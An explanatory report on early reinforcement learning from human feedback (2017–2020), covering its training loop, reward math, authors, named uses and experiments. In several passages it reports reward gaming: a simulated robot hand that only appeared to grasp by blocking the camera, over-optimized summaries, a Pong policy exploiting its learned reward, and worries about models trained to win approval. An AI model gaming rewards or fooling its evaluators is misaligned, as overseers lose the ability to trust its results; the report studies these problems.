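# What early research on fine-tuning from human feedback expected its products to be

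## The method and the sources from 2017 to 2020

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which output is better. Developers ask people to compare outputs, fit a model to their choices, and train the system to score well with that model rather than with a hand-written formula for good behavior. Researchers at OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, scaled the method up to modern neural networks between 2017 and 2020. They started with simulated robots and Atari video games, and by September 2020 the OpenAI group was training language models to summarize Reddit posts. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came out of the same line of work.

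The researchers who developed fine-tuning from human feedback were writing before any chat assistant trained this way existed. The questions here are which uses they expected, how they related a system's usefulness to its safety, and what they missed about chat assistants. Some of the answers depend on how the method works, especially what information it takes from people and what it leaves out.

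### The training loop

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts so as to collect more of it. An Atari game supplies the reward ready-made, as the score. Most tasks supply nothing of the kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version would often produce behavior that earns the reward without doing the job. Their alternative was to learn the reward from people, in a cycle:

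1. The policy, which is the system in training, produces outputs. In 2017 these were stretches of movement or game play, at first random.
2. A labeler, a person paid to compare or rate outputs, watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one. The labeler can also mark a tie, or decline to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. A reward model, a separate neural network, learns to predict the labelers' picks. It does so by assigning rewards to what the policy does, with higher rewards for what people tend to prefer.
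4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise its predicted reward. The changed policy produces new outputs, and labelers compare those in turn.

Christiano and colleagues cite many predecessors who had tried the idea on smaller problems before 2017, and they claimed the scale of their work as new. A deep reinforcement learning system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. With a reward model, people judge a small sample and the model scores the rest. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. DeepMind's own account of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), reports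 that a person had to review around 0.1% of the behavior.

The comparisons have to continue while the policy trains, because the changing policy reaches situations that no labeler has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate. If the reward model's estimate is too high there, training pushes the policy toward those situations. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran the steps in parallel. They also trained several reward models at once and sent labelers the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this selection rule crude, and it made results worse on some tasks.

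*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. This separation is useful only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume that this is true for many tasks, but note that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out. Judging becomes easier than producing again if the user also asks for an explanation. Labelers therefore do not have to demonstrate the task, but they must be able to recognize a good output.

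### From choices to a reward

Labelers supply choices, while the policy needs a number. To get from one to the other Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives output A the reward r_A and output B the reward r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

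For a video clip, r is the sum of the rewards at each moment, and for a summary it is a single score for the whole text.

The right-hand form depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction would be about 88% for a difference of 2 and 50% for no difference. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers set one by convention. Christiano and colleagues compare these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

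Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the model predicted A at 88% and the labeler chose A, the loss is about 0.13. If the labeler chose B, it is about 2.13, and the correction is much larger. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the two example predictions to about 71% and 84% and caps every prediction at 95%, since labelers sometimes choose wrongly even when the choice is obvious.

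In an earlier version of the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers rate outputs from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would use the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as labelers got used to a policy whose outputs were changing. Asking labelers to compare outputs avoids much of this, but it also limits what a reward can mean. A high reward is a prediction that these labelers, under these instructions and in the time they had, would pick this output over others. An output's accuracy, or its benefit to the person who receives it, affects the reward only as far as it affects the labelers' choices. Ziegler and colleagues met this problem at once, when their labelers favored summaries that copied whole sentences from the source.

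### Language models and the KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same loop to text. Their policy started as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model already trained to continue text from a large collection of web pages. Given a passage or an article, the policy produced a continuation or a summary. Labelers picked the best of four candidates, because reading the input takes time and comparing four makes better use of that time than comparing two. The comparison formula now divides each candidate's exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

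A robot that starts from random movement has nothing to lose. A pretrained language model already writes fluent English, and training on reward alone can destroy that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost, the KL penalty, from the reward, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the text produced, and r is the reward model's score. The fraction compares the text's probability under the policy in training (π) with its probability under the starting model (ρ), and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is the logarithm of the fraction averaged over the policy's outputs.

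If the policy has made a summary 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news articles. This gives a penalty of 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the summary more than 0.3 higher than the alternatives. For Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which lowers the penalty to 0.09.

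The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs, since the policy might otherwise converge on a single text. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of writing the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful. In tasks where labelers judged only style, such as how positive a continuation sounded, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, which nobody had asked the labelers to reward. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a policy trained without the penalty, with an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human labelers, and one continuation contains the words "easily easily easily!"

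Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the penalty but started from a larger model that they had first trained to imitate human-written summaries. The penalty now measured the policy's distance from that model. They also returned to comparing pairs of outputs, and collected the comparisons in large batches, which made it easier to check the labelers' work.

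A weak penalty allows over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the outputs less and less. OpenAI's post for general readers, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives an example. A 28-year-old had asked Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized summary includes the phrase "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by an obscene plea for a change of policy. Someone therefore has to choose the penalty's strength, and a poor choice can undo what was learned from the comparisons.

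### The documents and their authors

Most of the evidence about what these researchers expected comes from four papers and one product launch. The product was the OpenAI API, a paid interface that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2020) announced it on 11 June 2020. The same day, Vanian (2020) reported in the *Fortune* article *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that it was the laboratory's first commercial product.

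| Date | Source | Kind of document | Authors and employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Experiments on robots and games | OpenAI: Paul Christiano, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei. DeepMind: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Research agenda | DeepMind: Jan Leike, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini, Shane Legg. Mila (intern at DeepMind): David Krueger |
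| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Experiments on text | OpenAI: Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Product announcement | OpenAI: Greg Brockman, Mira Murati, Peter Welinder |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Experiments on summaries | OpenAI: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano |

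Brown had left OpenAI by the end of 2017. In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues list his employer as Google Brain and note that he did the work while at OpenAI.

Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and Christiano led the team behind the 2020 paper. Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and Radford worked on both language-model papers, those of 2019 and 2020. These papers therefore agree partly because some of the same people wrote them. Leike, Martic and Legg worked on both the 2017 experiments and the 2018 agenda, but the agenda shares no author with the two language-model papers. Ziegler and colleagues do thank Leike for comments. The agenda is good evidence of what DeepMind's safety researchers had in mind, but weaker evidence about the people training language models at OpenAI.

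Brockman, Murati and Welinder, who announced the API, wrote none of the four papers. They must have known about the research, since Brockman gave feedback on OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the 2019 paper. But the launch text gives the views of the company's product side, which the researchers may not have shared. The announcement was also updated on 18 September 2020, so some of its answers to common questions may have been written up to three months after the launch.

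### Named, tested and offered

These different kinds of documents support different conclusions, so this report distinguishes three kinds of use. A *named* use is one that a text mentions. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, list dialogue among the tasks to which their method could apply, along with machine translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music generation, but they report no experiments on any of these. A *tested* use is one that a team tried in an experiment, as the same team did with summaries of Reddit posts. An *offered* use is one that a company made available to customers. Tuning by human feedback was an offered use in June 2020, when OpenAI, in its launch announcement, invited API customers to improve performance on their own tasks with feedback from users or labelers.

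Stiennon and colleagues put far more work into testing summarization than into mentioning dialogue, which took one word in a list of future directions. The summarization work took about 80 contractors, thousands of hours of labeling, and roughly 320 GPU-days to fine-tune the larger model (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). That much effort shows a serious interest in summarization. Most papers in the field end with a list of future directions, written in part to show that a technique is general. This one covers "any task where humans can compare samples", which excludes very little. Dialogue later became a large business, and Stiennon and colleagues deserve some credit for seeing that it was possible, but the list doesn't show that they expected it, or expected it more than music generation.

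A test is stronger evidence, but of something narrower than it may seem, because researchers pick tasks they can learn from, and a task can be ideal for that while being of little interest to any customer. Christiano and colleagues used Atari games because a game has a true score, which they could hide from the policy during training and use to check the result. Nobody supposes they meant to sell a program that plays Atari. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization because the field had long worked on it and automatic measures of summary quality were poor.

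A product offer comes closest to a commercial expectation, since a company has to support what it sells. However, OpenAI sold the API as an interface for "virtually any English language task", and access began as a private beta. The offer of tuning by human feedback is firm evidence that OpenAI thought customers might want it, but the launch text leaves open what they would want it for.

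## Uses named in the papers and announcements

Between June 2017 and September 2020, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind named more than twenty uses for systems trained on human feedback, from scrambling an egg to writing a research paper. They gave few of these uses more than a sentence. An author's reason for choosing an example is often more informative than the example, because it shows which problem the author had in mind. The reasons changed much less than the examples did over this period.

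### June 2017: robots, games and tech support

Christiano and colleagues write that reinforcement learning systems need a way to receive complex goals if they are to "interact usefully with real-world environments". They argue that reinforcement learning would be useful for many more tasks if researchers did not have to write a reward function, which is difficult for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They say the same difficulty underlies the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives at odds with people's values, for which they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others.

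Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for a training method. It should work for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it, allow non-expert users to teach the system, scale to large problems, and use feedback economically. The requirement about non-expert users comes closest to describing a product, because it lets people who only want the job done train the system. But the paper does not describe these users or what they would want, and in the experiments the feedback came from contractors and the authors themselves. The conclusion calls the work a step towards "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks". It also expresses a long-run hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals" (a game score or a count of clicks, for example).

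The two laboratories published posts for general readers a day apart. OpenAI's post opens with a safety argument that people should not have to write goal functions by hand, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior. The post names no product. The practical advantage appears in a footnote, where the researchers report spending two hours writing a reward for a backflip by hand. The result was less elegant than the flip they had trained with less than an hour of feedback, and they expected feedback to be the quicker way to set a goal in many other cases.

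OpenAI's post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. They present it as a problem with that particular task, but it was also an early warning about the whole method, because the policy had learned to do what looks right to a person with a limited view.

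In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues begin with much larger hopes, mentioning climate change and healthcare, but these are for AI in general, and they say AI can fulfil them only if developers build it responsibly. They say the new method lets people "with no technical experience" teach a system a complex goal. They acknowledge that people still had to review hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before anyone could apply the method to real problems. They suggest feedback in natural language as a possible next step, but they discuss talking to a machine only as a way to train it.

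The most everyday list of uses comes from a news article, The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). Dario Amodei, one of the OpenAI authors, told the reporter that the results were limited to very simple environments. According to the article, the method could be useful for driving, organizing events, writing and tech support, where the reward is hard to quantify. The reporter paraphrased these examples, so the wording may not be Amodei's. Three of the four are jobs that people do mainly with language, although the research at the time involved no language. Tech support is closer to a later chat assistant than anything in the paper or in either post. In a direct quote, Amodei also suggests that people might give feedback in language, or point at the part of the screen that shows good behavior, because either would give the algorithm more information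 in less time.

### November 2018: an agent that does what its user intends

The DeepMind research agenda has the longest list of uses, and Leike and colleagues had a theory of what the uses have in common. They ask how to create agents "that behave in accordance with the user's intentions", which they call the agent alignment problem. An agent here is a program that receives observations and takes actions. It has a channel to a user instead of a ready-made reward. They leave the channel's form open, so the user might send comparisons, demonstrations, scores or something else. A solution is a policy whose behavior matches what the user intends, and the environment alone doesn't determine which policy that is. For example, two people with identical inboxes may want different replies to the same email, and would then need different policies.

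"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" says that machine learning should "go beyond games and improve human lives". Its main examples range from simple tasks, such as ordering food and answering emails, to complex ones, such as software engineering and running a business. The paper also says that reinforcement learning can describe "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". This claim is about how researchers can formulate tasks, and is little evidence of which tasks they expected to solve soon.

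Other examples illustrate dangers, such as a personal assistant writing an email it never should or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. An agent that picks music has fewer chances to do damage than one that cleans a room. The personal assistant best fits what companies later sold, but Leike and colleagues mention it only to illustrate unacceptable outcomes. A programmer can restart a simulation after a mistake but can't take back an email that has been sent.

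The two most ambitious examples are an agent that writes a fantasy novel and one that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Both are included because a person would struggle to judge the results. Reading a whole novel for every item of feedback, for instance, would take far too long. Leike and colleagues therefore propose recursive reward modeling, in which people train simpler agents to help them judge a more capable one. For the novel, the helpers would summarize the plot and character development, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. For the paper, a helper would review whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the results are new. The agenda proposes these helpers as a way for people to supervise the more capable agent, though an author or editor might also pay for such help.

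Leike and colleagues want a solution to have three properties. It should keep working as agents become more capable than people, it should be good enough in practice without having to solve every safety problem, and it should be economical, meaning that aligned agents should cost no more to train than other agents and perform no worse. They reason that if an aligned agent is slower to train or less capable, some developers will build the unaligned one.

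Christiano made the same argument at more length while working at OpenAI, in the interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. It was published by 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with a large social impact. He expected a trade-off between AI that is as effective as possible and AI that reliably does what people want, and developers under competitive pressure would tend to choose effectiveness. Developers could agree among themselves not to do this, or researchers could remove the trade-off, so that the safer system is also the one people would choose for its performance.

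On this view, a safe but less useful system does not improve safety much, because people will use something else. Leike and colleagues consider whether their own method and its rivals would be competitive. They think reward modeling could be, partly because people do not have to comment on everything the agent does. The user judges only the outcome, and the algorithm has to work out which of many actions produced it. Developers can also replace the learning algorithm with a better one. They argue that training an agent to imitate people is less competitive, since a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it imitates. They also doubt that a method that copies an expert's reasoning step by step would be competitive.

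The argument depends on a method that costs nothing extra, and in 2018 nobody had shown that one existed. Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed and that their agenda is not a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out. They were more confident that there would be demand. They compare alignment research to early work on making computer vision robust, and expect it to address bottlenecks in using machine learning before they arise. They expected customers to want alignment itself, because an agent that ignores its user's intentions is of little use for answering email or running a company.

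### September 2019: the case for dialogue

Ziegler and colleagues, the first of these groups to train language models, end their paper by calling the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". They give a separate argument for each, and conversation with people matters to both.

The capability half starts from a weakness of ordinary language model training. A model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, but when it writes on its own, it continues from its own words. A small mistake leads to a context unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Training on human text alone does not correct this, because the model gets no feedback on its own writing. Reinforcement learning does train on the model's own output, but it needs a reward. The usual automatic scores in 2019 were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries,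 both of which count overlaps with a text that a person wrote. Ziegler and colleagues cite a finding by Romain Paulus and others that training on such a score can make the writing worse. This leaves human judgment as the source of the reward.

They write that all this is "particularly relevant" to dialogue, for two reasons. Conversations are long, so a model has more chances to drift away from what it saw in training. The goal of a conversation is also difficult to define without the person who takes part in it. A programmer can compare a summary with a reference summary, however crudely, but nobody can write the reference for a conversation in advance, because the right reply depends on what the other person has said and wants.

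The safety half is about supervising tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. By 2019 researchers had proposed several ways of helping them. In amplification, the person judges with help from copies of the system in training. In debate, two systems argue about a question and the person decides which one made the most true and useful statements. In recursive reward modeling, from the DeepMind agenda, the person gets help from systems trained earlier. All of these methods require machines and people to exchange complex ideas, which people do in natural language. Ziegler and colleagues concede that language models were probably not ready to carry out these methods in full, but they cite an experiment by Ethan Perez and others in which debate already improved a question-answering system, as long as the debaters quoted from a source text.

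The paper presents dialogue both as a task that a model should do well and, for safety, as the channel through which people find out what a model is doing and tell it what they value. OpenAI's accompanying post stresses the safety role. OpenAI wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which it considered essential for "extracting information about human values". Neither text explains what a person might want from such a conversation, whether advice, company, or help with a letter. OpenAI had a clear technical reason for training dialogue models on feedback and published it more than three years before ChatGPT's first full year of use, but the same reason would have applied to a tutoring program or a customer service line.

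In its post, OpenAI also writes that, on the safety side, reward learning allows "important criteria like 'don't lie'" to count during training. Truthfulness is also part of what makes a summary worth reading, so safety and usefulness are hard to separate here. The instructions to the labelers show the same overlap. Ziegler and colleagues asked them to favor a summary that is "useful and a good summary in general", states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, but did not say what it should be useful for. In the task of continuing a story in a positive mood, labelers were to treat sexually explicit or offensive passages as strongly negative, however cheerful the tone. Ziegler and colleagues did not ask for separate judgments of usefulness and safety, so the rule against offensive content and the rule about style both shaped the same choice and the same reward.

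### September 2020: summaries, recommendations and misuse

A year later, OpenAI's post on its summarization work gave both a long-term and a short-term aim. The long-term aim was safety, because OpenAI expected alignment with people's goals to become very important as models grew more powerful. In the short term, it wanted to find out whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks". OpenAI objected that a model trained to predict what a person would write may invent facts when it is unsure or reproduce social prejudice, since people do both. It wanted "high-quality answers" instead, which is a reasonable description of what users want from a chat assistant, although the post uses the phrase to introduce a study of summaries.

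Stiennon and colleagues treated summarization as a place to practise while errors still did little harm. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot, because anyone can read the original. Their longer-term concern was that mistakes would become harder to notice and more serious as systems took on more important work.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" lists further tasks for the method, from dialogue to music generation. The researchers expected it to matter most for long outputs, where models trained only on human text tend to degenerate. This extends half of the previous year's argument for dialogue to any long text. They were most interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and OpenAI's post gives the example of questions whose answers take a lot of research to verify. The post proposes giving evaluators tools, which people could also improve with feedback.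 This resembles DeepMind's 2018 agenda, which the paper cites.

Stiennon and colleagues make their most specific remarks about society in the paper's statement of broader impacts. They write that many applications optimize a simple measure that only roughly matches what the designer intends, such as YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. Training such systems on human preferences, they suggest, might serve people's well-being better. They also suggest that a car trained to imitate human drivers may be much less safe than one trained to drive as people prefer, presumably because people recognize better driving than they practise. Neither example involves a language model, and only the recommendations were part of a product that already had many users.

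The statement continues with warnings:

- Malicious actors could use human feedback to make a language model more persuasive and manipulate what people believe.
- They could train a model to make people dependent on the technology.
- They could produce large amounts of toxic text to hurt particular individuals.
- Better methods will make it easier to automate jobs, and many people could lose theirs unless governments adopt policies to soften the effects.
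- Models trained on Reddit posts can write biased or offensive summaries, so developers should study the possible harms before they put them into products.

Stiennon and colleagues say in their 2020 impact statement that there are few obvious solutions to deliberate misuse. The statement presents persuasion and dependence only as harms that bad people might seek on purpose, but both might also come about without ill intent. If labelers choose persuasive answers a little more often than accurate ones, training will favor persuasion even though everyone involved means well. Stiennon and colleagues could have drawn this argument from earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues had reported labelers who rewarded something other than what the researchers had asked for, and the robot hand of 2017 had fooled its evaluators. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano worries about a world in which it is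 easy to train AI systems "to get users to press the button saying that the AI did well". He was speaking generally about systems much more powerful than those of the time, but his remark describes the harm that follows from rewarding approval.

### Whose wishes the system should follow

In the backflip experiment, the same researchers wanted the backflip, compared the clips and watched the result. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" still uses different words for the person in charge, and once a system has customers, those words refer to different people.

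Christiano and colleagues write of a "human overseer". Informally, the agent's goal is to behave in ways this person prefers while asking as few questions as possible. The word "overseer" suggests someone who supervises a machine, but leaves open whether that person also benefits from its work. Elsewhere they write of users, and in the last paragraph of human values in general, but work with simulated robots did not require them to choose among these.

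Leike and colleagues consider one agent and one user, who both trains the agent and benefits from it. They set aside what they call the preference payload, which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when an agent ought to disobey. They grant that these questions are important, but claim that their approach is compatible with any answer as long as people supply enough feedback. That is plausible for an agent that orders dinner, but less convincing for one that runs a business, which is also on their list. Such an agent's decisions affect employees and customers, whose intentions play no part in its training unless the user cares about them.

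In the language experiments, the researchers set the standard and labelers applied it. Ziegler and colleagues regret a mismatch between the quality "we wanted our model to learn" and what the labelers actually rewarded. Stiennon and colleagues define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They could not make all the comparisons themselves, so they hired labelers and trained them to agree with the researchers. The people who wrote the Reddit posts and those who might read the summaries had no say. Labelers judged how faithfully a summary would convey the post to an imagined reader who saw only the summary.

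In their 2020 impact statement, Stiennon and colleagues say their main motivation was the potential benefits of aligning algorithms with "the designer's preferences", and they also expect gains for human well-being. In the click-bait example, following those preferences serves viewers' well-being only if the people who run the service care about it. If they mainly want viewers to keep watching, a system that follows their preferences more exactly will be better at keeping viewers there. The method cannot correct an owner's aims, and OpenAI lists a similar limitation in its post, saying that training from feedback optimizes for a behavior somebody has already chosen and does not determine what that behavior should be.

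For tasks on which people disagree, Stiennon and colleagues say that the researchers' own judgments are probably not the right standard. They propose that developers involve people from the groups the technology affects in deciding what counts as good behavior, and hire them as labelers. This proposal goes further than the earlier papers, but it leaves open how many groups to include and what to do when their members choose differently. A reward model trained on all their choices would predict some mixture of them, and the mixture would depend on whom the developer had hired.

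A system's designer, user and labeler may prefer different answers. Suppose an online shop uses a trained model to answer customers who ask which of two vacuum cleaners to buy. The shop's owner, as designer, prefers the more profitable one. The customer, as user, wants to know which is better. The labeler has never used either and picks the answer that reads best under the shop's instructions. Under the 2018 definition, the model should follow the customer's preference, but under the 2020 impact statement, taken literally, it should follow the owner's. The training data contains only the labeler's choice. None of the four groups of authors discusses a case like this, in which someone other than the user pays for the system.

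### Did the authors write these passages for reviewers?

Such passages may be poor evidence of what researchers expected. An introduction has to persuade reviewers that a problem is important, so authors choose appealing examples. By 2020, machine learning conferences had also begun to ask for statements of social impact, so a warning may be there only because the section was required. If the passages were written to satisfy reviewers, the stated purposes should change when the same people speak to anyone else.

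"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) opens with useful systems, while OpenAI's post about the same experiments opens with safe ones. Amodei gave The Register a list of everyday jobs that appears in neither text. The researchers probably used a kitchen robot as an example in the paper because their experiments included simulated robots. At least one of them probably had office work in mind as well, though a reader who had only the paper would have concluded that they were mainly thinking of robots.

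The concern for safety is harder to explain as an attempt to please reviewers. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano says the growing discussion of AI safety had left people in machine learning "maybe being a little bit annoyed". If his impression is accurate, a paragraph about the dangers of misaligned AI was more likely to irritate a reviewer than to win one over. The papers, if anything, understate his motive, because he goes much further in the interview. He expects machines to make most of the world's decisions eventually, and mentions governing, law enforcement and running a company as things people will want AI to help with.

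The worry behind the click-bait example also appears outside the impact statement. In the interview, Christiano fears systems that people have trained to maximize profits or the time users spend on websites, because such targets are easy to train for. The 2017 paper makes the same point when it contrasts human values with low-complexity goals. Christiano co-wrote both the paper and the impact statement, so he is unlikely to have made up the worry to fill a section. Amodei mentions driving to a reporter in 2017, and it appears again in the 2020 impact statement, which he co-wrote.

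Of the five future tasks listed in 2020, only dialogue is supported by an argument, which appears in the 2019 paper. The earlier papers and posts contain nothing like the warning about dependence on the technology. That warning may reflect real concern, or it may be what a careful author writes when asked to think of possible misuse. We can't tell which from a single clause.

Interviews and posts also address particular audiences. 80,000 Hours has listeners who already worry about advanced AI, a reporter needs examples that readers will recognize, and OpenAI ended its 2017 and 2020 posts by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Because these audiences want different things, the points made to all of them are more credible. The researchers told every audience that people often cannot write down what they want and that human judgment can take the place of a formula, but they did not mention any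 one product to every audience.

### Named uses by source

The uses closest to a chat assistant are tech support in 2017, a personal assistant in 2018, and dialogue in 2019 and 2020. Dialogue is the only one of these for which the authors explained why human feedback would be needed. The table lists the uses each source names and the person whose judgment or wishes its authors had in mind.

| Source | Uses named | Whose judgment or wishes |
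|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Cleaning a table, scrambling an egg, unspecified "real-world tasks" | A human overseer; non-expert users |
| Leike and colleagues, DeepMind post, June 2017 | Climate change and healthcare, as uses of AI in general | People with no technical experience |
| OpenAI, post of June 2017 | No product; setting goals faster than by hand | A human evaluator |
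| The Register, June 2017 | Driving, organizing events, writing, tech support | A human evaluator |
| Leike and colleagues, agenda, November 2018 | Ordering food, answering emails, software engineering, running a business, personal assistance, cooking, choosing music, cleaning a room, writing a novel, writing a research paper | A single user |
| 80,000 Hours, interview with Christiano | Governing, law enforcement, running a company | "We", or the person who built the system |
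| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Dialogue, summaries, text in a given style, helping people supervise other systems | The authors, through labelers |
| OpenAI, post of September 2019 | "Machines talking to humans", summaries, text in a given style | The authors, through labelers |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Summaries, dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis, music generation, recommendations, driving | The designer; affected groups where people disagree |
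| OpenAI, post on the summarization work | Summaries, answers that take long research to verify | The authors, through labelers; affected groups where people disagree |

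## What the experiments measured, from simulated robots to Reddit summaries

In their 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, the researchers tested only two of the uses they had named, summaries and text in a given style. Their other experiments were on simulated robots and video games. How they measured success is evidence of what they accepted as useful behavior. In 2017 success mostly meant a high score in a game whose score the policy could not see. By 2020 it meant that paid readers preferred a program's summary to the one a Reddit user had written. A customer would care more about the summaries, but a program can more easily succeed at them for the wrong reasons, because there is no score to check the readers' preferences against.

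### Robots and games with a hidden score

Most of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used already had a reward written by a programmer. They hid this reward during training and used it to check the result. For three new behaviors no reward existed, so the researchers described the goal in words and published videos of the result. They write that their method would be useful in practice for tasks like these three, but nearly all the performance figures in the paper come from tasks that already had a reward and so did not need it.

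The researchers took care to hide the reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, and they stopped ending a robot's run when it fell over, because the ending would have given the policy a hint. They also dropped a penalty for large torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints), because a person watching a clip cannot see them. That was sensible for a test, but the owner of a real robot might care a great deal about joint wear, and labelers who only watch clips could not teach the robot to limit it.

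Most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short description of each task and the general instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also used simulated labelers, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. But on Ant, a simulated walking robot, human labelers did clearly better, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

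The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, a policy trained on human choices beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. A policy that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, but labelers gave it credit for getting closer. In Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never cleared the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. They ran each task only once with human labelers, so some of these differences may be chance.

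A footnote in the paper compares the cost of computing with the cost of human labor. A rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $700 a month, so training on an Atari game, which took about a day, cost roughly $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as labor. Halving the number of comparisons would reduce the cost of a run from about $61 to $43.

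These figures made human feedback look practical, but they leave out the cost of recruiting people, writing instructions and checking answers. They also assume work that anyone can do in a few seconds at the minimum wage. The three new behaviors also took few comparisons: 900 for the backflip, 800 for getting a simulated robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 for keeping level with other cars in Enduro. The researchers supplied these comparisons themselves, so the results show how few an expert needs to get the behavior they have in mind. Non-expert users, for whom the paper says the method should work, might have needed more.

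The hidden score was most useful when something went wrong. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless identical rallies. It earned a high learned reward despite a poor true score. For tasks such as summarizing, researchers have no true score and can only ask people again.

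### Style and summaries in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book for about a sentence, in a happy mood in one task and with vivid physical description in the other. Training used 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations. Three labelers then compared the trained model's continuation with the starting model's on each of 1,024 passages, and the majority preference counted. The trained model was preferred on 88% of the passages for mood and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement over 5,000.

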